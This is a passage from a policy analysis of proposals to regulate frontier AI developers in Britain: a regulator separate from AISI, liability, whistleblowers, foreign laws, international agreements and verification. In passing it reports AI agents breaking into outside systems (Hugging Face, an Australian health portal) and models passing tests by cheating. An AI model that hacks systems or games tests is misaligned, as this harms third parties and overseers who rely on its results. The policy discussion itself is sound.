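The National Cyber Security Centre faces the same problem with companies that hackers have attacked. It has agreed not to tell the Information Commissioner, who can impose fines, what a company has told it in confidence unless the company consents. Companies therefore have less reason to hesitate before asking for help.

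Keeping the regulator separate from AISI also protects AISI's science. AISI's researchers often publish faults in their own methods, such as tests that models passed by cheating. If AISI had approved a model based on such a test, it would have a reason to play down the fault, and the developer's rivals would have a reason to sue over it.

But it would be absurd for AISI to maintain complete confidentiality if it knew that a model was dangerous and the regulator was about to approve it. The best solution is probably to require the developer to report test results and known weaknesses directly to the regulator, so that the regulator does not depend on confidential information from AISI. AISI could keep exploratory conversations private, except when there is serious and immediate danger.

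The drawback is that the regulator would compete with AISI for the same scarce experts. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so if the regulator hired 30 of them, AISI would lose more than a quarter of its technical team. Britain's nuclear regulator employs its own specialist inspectors and recovers most of its costs from the industry. A levy on the largest AI developers could likewise pay for competitive salaries. Even so, the regulator should probably start small, buy most of its testing from AISI and licensed evaluators, and employ enough experts to recognise a poor report.

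ControlAI has proposed the opposite design, in which AISI would regulate frontier models. That would avoid the duplication and leave the decision to the people who understand the evidence. But it would also give AISI the power to punish the developers it relies on for candour and access, and a single bad decision could discredit all of its research.

Lord Holmes's 2023 bill proposed a different kind of body, an AI Authority that would look for gaps between existing regulators, keep their approaches consistent and accredit independent AI auditors. In a Lords debate on an AI regulation bill on 4 June 2026, a peer also called for AI responsible officers across business, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Such an officer could help a bank use AI properly but would have little effect on how a developer trains a model.

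The body proposed by the human rights committee would have more power than the one Holmes proposed and a wider remit than the business committee's regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, it proposes one organisation that would take complaints, write codes of practice and penalise companies across the whole supply chain. The organisation would also enforce bans on some uses, perhaps including subliminal manipulation.

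If OpenAI had run its July tests in Britain, the business committee's regulator could have stopped them, but Holmes's authority could only have reported the gap. A body that also handled complaints about facial recognition and recruitment software might have had the power to stop the tests, but could easily have been occupied with other work.

### Liability and whistleblowers

If an AI agent harms a business in Britain, the business can sue for negligence, but it has to prove that somebody was careless and that this caused the loss. The developer usually holds the evidence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it does not cover damage to business property and probably does not cover software supplied on its own.

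The business committee wants the law to clarify who in the supply chain is responsible, and to give victims a way to seek redress. The human rights committee suggests the sound principle that the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. Under that principle, the duty falls on a hospital that ignores its agent's warnings, and on a developer whose test agent breaks into a stranger's computers.

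Courts could apply the principle more easily if Parliament required developers to keep records of their agents' actions and told courts to presume fault when a developer could not produce them. A lawsuit in California may show how far existing law can go. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, seeking to hold the company liable for cyber-attacks by its agents. But compensation comes only after the damage, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe, so liability alone gives companies too little reason to avoid one.

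The committee also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Employers have had a similar duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect the public as well as their staff, so far as is reasonably practicable. If the regulator prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A duty like this covers dangers that the law's drafters did not foresee, but developers would want guidance on what "reasonable" means when nobody has a proven method of control.

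Sometimes only the staff know that a safety case is misleading. Former employees told the committee that commercial pressure, contracts and money discourage people from speaking out. Staff may receive a large part of their pay in shares, which lose value if a warning delays a launch.

British law already protects workers who, in the public interest, report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, and a contract cannot remove this protection. It may not cover an engineer worried about an unreleased model, however. No law requires the developer to keep the model under control, so the company may not have breached a legal duty, and the danger may seem too remote. New statutory duties on developers would therefore strengthen whistleblowers' position even if Parliament did not change employment law.

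The committee also wants protected reporting channels. Ministers could add the new regulator to the list of official bodies to which workers can report concerns under easier conditions than those for going to the press. The regulator would investigate the warning, and employment tribunals would still decide on compensation. California's advisers want to extend their state's protection to contractors and former employees, whom British law already covers to some extent.

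### Binding laws elsewhere

No other government has quite the regulator that the committee describes, but the European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier developers.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
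| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 training operations, with most duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and incidents, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same large developers as in California | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

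For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while an American fine of $1 million would equal about 26 minutes' revenue. Several violations could multiply the American fines, but a rich developer might still treat them as a cost of doing business.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which neither American state law allows. However, the Act's duties depend on a model reaching the European market, so a model that a company keeps purely for its own research can fall outside them. SB 53 is better on this point because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

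None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before release. They also largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. California and New York require a developer to publish its own framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, lets each developer choose its own criteria, although the Commission can challenge them.

New York's experience suggests that the power to refuse release is the hardest part to pass. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition.

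California may go further if its legislature approves the November recommendations, which include cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and giving the state power to cap such research. A bill in Congress would have federally licensed organisations audit frontier developers, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

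Britain could combine Europe's turnover-based fines, California's coverage of internal use, and the committee's idea of having ministers set limits. Developers already prepare much of the necessary paperwork for the other laws, so a British bill that accepted the same documents would cost them less than critics might expect.

### Dario Amodei's outline

Some of the committee's ideas have unexpected support from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The outline he published for the US Congress on 30 November also includes risk assessments before training, outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Amodei would place evaluators inside companies, which goes further than a visit before release.

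He proposes a wait before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. Anthropic's own 14-day trial would allow 26. The wait limits how often a developer can build a new generation but not how much each one improves on the last, so the rule also needs the safety thresholds he proposes.

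He rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology can be made safe. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who introduced the American bill to ban superintelligence, called for the ban again the same night. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, said that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

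Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before with official endorsement. Their criticism applies equally to the British committee. METR's review partly supports them, since its reviewers doubted their own ability to detect a higher risk. But the reviewers did find weaknesses that the public could not see, and a regulator able to refuse permission could have acted on them. The risk that approval would be worthless is a reason for a regulator to normally refuse permission when the evidence is poor.

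Other critics doubt Amodei's sincerity more than the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but pointed out that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. Bullock said the bill, an industry draft, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei has since promised to make legislation one of his top priorities and to leave American states largely free to set stronger rules.

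NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the audits and data-sharing in the congressional bill could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is real, because an evaluator with employee-like access would see much of the information a rival would pay for. Licensing, security checks and a ban on working for competitors would reduce the risk. OpenAI has made a better commercial argument, in favour of common rules. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it wants industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster rivals.

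### The government's reply so far

Ministers do not have to accept the committee's recommendations, and early signs suggest they may not. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that developers must allow independent testing. The next day an interviewer asked Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, whether the law could force them to. He said Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He thought having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the developers and no regulation.

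Andy Burnham is also seeking independent checks, but through the international agreement that 10 Downing Street described. The committee wants ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, and says that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards in the UK.

The present parliamentary session began only in May 2026, so a bill in the next session may be a long way off, and the regulator would then need time to hire staff and write rules. The Tony Blair Institute has raised the possibility of giving ministers interim powers until a permanent frontier regulator exists. A short Act could protect staff who report dangers and require developers to disclose high-risk training. It could defer the power to refuse release until a regulator was competent to use it.

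## Can British law bind developers based abroad?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds raised the most serious objection to all of these proposals. He does not think any one country can deal with the risks by passing a law, because frontier models come from the United States and, after a lag, from China. Nation.Cymru reported that he told the BBC a legal duty to allow testing would be "counterproductive" if it led to Britain losing access to the models, and that people may want such steps because they are "emotionally satisfying".

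Reynolds claims that Britain could not enforce such a law against foreign developers, and that they would respond to it by keeping their models out of Britain. These claims are in some tension, because a company has little reason to leave a country that can't enforce its law against it. But each could be true of a different duty. Britain could enforce a rule about models on sale in Britain, and a developer could avoid it by not selling there. A rule about training in California would be much harder to enforce, and for that reason less likely to make developers withdraw.

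Ministers have not been consistent. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that in September, British officials told developers they expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate for it. The threat works only if developers believe it, but Reynolds has now told them that such a law would hurt Britain.

### What Britain could use against a foreign developer

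Britain's most obvious leverage over foreign developers is its AI market, the third largest after the United States and China, according to the Reuters report *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* in The Business Times. To use invented figures, suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion makes $200 million a year in profit from British customers. It would probably accept a duty that cost $20 million a year. A fine of 10 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $2 billion, or ten years of British profit, and a company that expected to pay it would do better to leave. A very large maximum fine can therefore deter a company that wants to stay, but Britain could not count on collecting it from a company willing to leave.

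Public contracts are a simpler way to bind foreign developers. A department could refuse to buy a model unless its developer agreed to report incidents and give AISI access before release. This needs no new Act, because the contract itself would bind a foreign company that signed it. But a developer that didn't want the contract would have no such obligations, and officials would have to be willing to go without the product.

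The companies also have staff in London. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, Anthropic has announced offices for 800 employees, and OpenAI planned to double its London staff from 200, as Shehadi reported in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (2026). Parliament could regulate their research even if the chips they use are abroad. An inspector could enter the office, and a court could order the company to produce documents. A developer might respond by moving its most sensitive work and records to California. That would be hardest for Google DeepMind, which has far more of its researchers in London than the American companies do.

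Data centres give Britain less leverage, because most frontier training happens elsewhere. In April OpenAI shelved plans for a British data centre, citing copyright uncertainty and high energy costs, Shehadi reported. That month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, argued that Britain should become a "keystone" of the industry, too useful for others to exclude, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Tom Ough of UnHerd thinks Britain could become one by developing open-weight models and building far more data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Each of these steps would take years.

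Ministers can also act through British customers. The orders against risky vendors in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill adapt the powers with which ministers restricted Huawei's equipment in 5G networks, as Martin explained in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (2026). Ministers would not have to send the vendor a copy of the new orders. These orders are probably Britain's most dependable way to control a foreign product, but using one on a frontier model would cause the loss of access that Reynolds fears.

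### How two existing laws reach foreign companies

British data protection law and the Online Safety Act can both apply to a company with no office in Britain. Data protection law applies if the company offers goods or services to people in Britain or monitors their behaviour there. The Online Safety Act covers a foreign service if, for example, it has a significant number of British users.

Results of enforcement against foreign companies have depended on how much British business they had to lose. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO, the data protection regulator, raised concerns. Meta resumed the plan that September after making it easier for users to object. Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from the internet for facial recognition, had no comparable British business. The ICO fined it more than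 £7.5 million in May 2022, but Clearview appealed, and it took the ICO until October 2025 to win a ruling that the law applied to the company.

Online safety law has a similar record. When new duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, large foreign services, including Reddit and Pornhub, introduced age checks for British users. The American message board 4chan ignored requests for information from the regulator, Ofcom, and sued it in an American court. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October, but 4chan refused to pay. American courts do not normally enforce foreign fines.

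OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much more like Meta than 4chan. They have offices, customers and a reputation to protect in Britain, so they would probably comply with a duty if they could afford to, unless the US government told them not to.

Developers based abroad might still do only what the law strictly required. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing, as reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The researchers found Google's and Anthropic's summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI's was in a general help page. These companies had not left Europe to avoid the duty, but summaries do little good if they are so hard to find. A British law would need to specify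 where and in what form developers must publish, and someone would have to check that they complied.

### Whether developers would withhold their models

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Critics of the cyber bill have already used its headline figures. The study covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release in Britain and the EU with its release in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

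Companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK (about 26) and 11 per cent in the EU (about 41). The researchers counted 68 cases in total, so they seem to have counted a model twice if a company held it back in both places. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

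The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text-only models. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in Britain and the EU in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, but GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced it more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A British AI regulator could therefore prevent some delays just by publishing clear guidance early.

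Most of the delays were less serious than the percentages make them look. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but European software developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta held back about 15 per cent of its releases in Britain, roughly twice the average. Delays have also become rarer, and no public releases were delayed in the first five months of 2026.

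The study cannot show how companies would react to a frontier safety law, because neither Britain nor the EU was enforcing one during the period it covers. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study's data end. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything. Privacy law can also be much more expensive to obey than a testing duty, because it may require a developer to change its training data, while sharing existing safety results costs relatively little.

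There is also some doubt about the causes, because a company that dislikes a regulation has a reason to blame it in public for a delay that had several causes. The 7 per cent is also a poor measure of what British users lost, because it gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, as concluding that policymakers should consider delays as one factor when they design AI rules.

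GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation. The US order in June cut Britain off from two Anthropic models although Britain had no frontier AI law to object to, so going without a law does not guarantee access. Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026) compares this with Trident, the nuclear weapons programme for which Britain depends on American technical support. That dependence ties Britain to the United States, while an AI ban could shut it out of a technology altogether.

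Reynolds could reply that a law would give Washington another reason to cut Britain off, which is more plausible than a developer leaving to save money. The Trump administration has used tariffs to press the EU to ease its digital rules, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. It has even opposed American states that tried to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. But at a G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum on standards for advanced models, and another executive at the company said he hoped the standards would help to ensure continued access to the models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. On that view, countries that accept common safety rules would be more likely to keep their access.

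Parliament could lower the risk by adding few new requirements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that overly strict rules could deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, while doing nothing would leave Britain with few tools to protect them. It recommends staying close to the EU's requirements for the most powerful models and to the commitments that companies made in Seoul. A developer that already meets a requirement in the EU would save almost nothing by leaving Britain to avoid the same one. The study also argues that other countries are more likely to follow the EU's rules than Britain's, because the EU's market is larger. This is a reason for Britain not to write different rules unless it needs them.

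### The head of MI6 on independent testing

In a speech at the Doha Forum in Qatar, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for independent testing. She wants the tests done before release and wants them to cover open-weight models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026). She also said the laboratories' commitment to human supervision "needs to be made concrete", as reported in LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*.

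Metreweli did not ask for a law, however. She expects regulation to lag behind the technology, and urged people "not to wait to be compelled" but to develop a moral framework that can adapt. The day before, King Charles had launched the Dumfries House Principles for responsible AI, which Nvidia and other companies had agreed. Principles can be ready sooner than an Act, but a company can drop them when a competitor gets ahead, which is when a law matters most.

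CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* quotes her as saying, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." This supports Reynolds's concern about access. If a developer withdrew a model from Britain, criminals abroad could still use it against British hospitals, but the people defending those hospitals could not use it. Her point also means that Britain needs to know about dangerous models that nobody sells there, and a developer has little commercial reason to tell the government about them.

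She contrasted AISI's budget, which she put at £80 million a year, with the roughly $2 trillion that companies worldwide spend on AI, according to Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026). AISI's own figure is £66 million, but either amount is a tiny fraction of what companies spend. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so AISI needs far less money than the companies do. It can save money by dividing the work with institutes in other countries.

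### Cooperation between institutes

AISI already shares its methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, and through agreements with individual countries. On 25 May 2026 Kanishka Narayan signed an agreement with Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant technology minister, in Canberra. The two countries' institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, research new risks together and develop best practice for testing, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

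The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it gives neither institute any power over a developer. It would not have helped in September, because no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. It should be more useful after an incident. Once Australian officials knew that an agent had breached their Medicare portal, they could have told AISI what traces to look for in NHS systems. But Australia learned of the breach late, and the institutes can't share a developer's warning unless the developer has given them one.

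### What the Manchester Compact could bind anyone to

Andy Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree the Manchester Compact when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027 (dates from IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The table lists his four principles, taken from 10 Downing Street. The other columns suggest how a country could turn each principle into a duty and how others could spot a breach.

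| Principle | Possible duty on developers | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Monitor agents live, protect their records and let outsiders test the shutdown system | The system fails a drill, or the monitors miss an incident |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Tell every affected government within a fixed time | A victim finds a break-in that the developer knew about and did not report |
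| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Give evaluators access before release and during internal use | An evaluator reports that the developer refused access |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and kept from bad actors | Show that safeguards withstand skilled attackers for a set time | An evaluator breaks the safeguards sooner |

Nobody can guarantee the first principle, because there is no proven method of making an AI system do what people want, so a law could only require precautions. Incident reporting is the easiest to agree on, because a deadline is clear and a developer does not have to reveal how it built its model. Only the part of the fourth principle about bad actors could become a duty, because the rest is an aspiration.

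Burnham cites the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. He told the United Nations in September that the G20 had set up small working groups to draft principles, which each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas* (2026). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, likened Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in response to the crisis and which he once chaired. The board's standards have no legal force until member countries write them into national law, and members review one another's progress.

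A compact of this kind would bind governments only politically, and it would not bind companies until national parliaments acted. Reynolds prefers work with international partners to a British law, but Britain would probably need a law to meet its own commitments under the compact. Ministers would also find it awkward to ask the rest of the G20 to guarantee independent checks while developers in London could still refuse them.

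### Who would agree

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China to take part. According to LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*, Reynolds said that a global pause on the most advanced AI would also have to include the US. He doubted that a pause was possible now but did not rule one out in the future.

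Donald Trump will be hard to persuade. Hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme of control". That month every G20 member, including Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text under which governments should regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. Burnham's four guardrails are compatible with the wording of the principles, but the new regulator that the Commons business committee wants would not be.

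China also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which shows that it will sign an AI text that requires very little. Metreweli thinks Britain could agree with China on crisis hotlines, telling each other about incidents, and the principle that people stay in control. She pointed out that China's laboratories lead in open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so its cooperation matters. There is a good deal of mistrust to overcome. In September a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, Business Standard reported.

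Britain could also start with a smaller group of countries. On 21 September, 22 leaders backed a call by Finland and Norway for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access, and shared reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore creating a new institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passes defined thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Britain, France, the United States and China did not sign.

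Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and said Burnham should have joined them. He thought Burnham held back partly to protect AISI's special access to American models. Burnham says his G20 plan will bring in proposals like Norway's.

A smaller group of countries could not stop an American developer from training a dangerous model, but it would give the developer more reason to stay in their markets. A company might give up $200 million a year in British profit to avoid a duty. If the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore imposed the same duty, the company would have to give up several large markets to avoid it. The countries could also accept one another's test results, so that a developer faced one evaluation instead of five.

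### Checking that a promise has been kept

Victims would provide useful evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian portal left traces on other people's systems. If every country in the compact collected victims' reports, officials could compare them with what developers had disclosed. This would catch a developer that hid an attack on outsiders, but not one that hid a failure inside its own network.

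Institutes could also repeat one another's tests if they had the same version of the model. A developer could supply each checkpoint with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. Two institutes that held the files could compare codes to confirm that they had the same model, though a match would not show that the model was safe. If the developer kept the files and gave only remote access, as it usually does, an inspector would have to check the code on the developer's own machines.

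Secret training is harder to detect. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Kendall said in April that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would have few owners to deal with at first. But they could not tell from electricity use alone whether a data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions, so they would need records of what the chips were doing.

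Suppose inspectors visited a random fifth of the relevant sites each year and always recognised a forbidden project. A project at a single site would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping inspection in the first year and a 51 per cent chance of escaping for three years (0.8^3). Most training runs finish in months, so random visits would have to be much more frequent, or the chips would need to keep records that inspectors could read afterwards.

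An inspector also needs a standard to measure against. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute said it wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements on developers. If that best practice requires only "appropriate" monitoring, almost any developer could claim to meet it. A standard that set the longest time an agent may run unmonitored, or a deadline for reporting a break-in, would let inspectors from different countries reach the same answer.

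Foreign inspectors would need the host government's consent to enter an American or Chinese data centre. Britain could make the first offer by inviting evaluators from partner countries to examine how Google DeepMind monitors its agents in London. Ministers could try to arrange this now with the company's agreement, but would need an Act of Parliament to require it.
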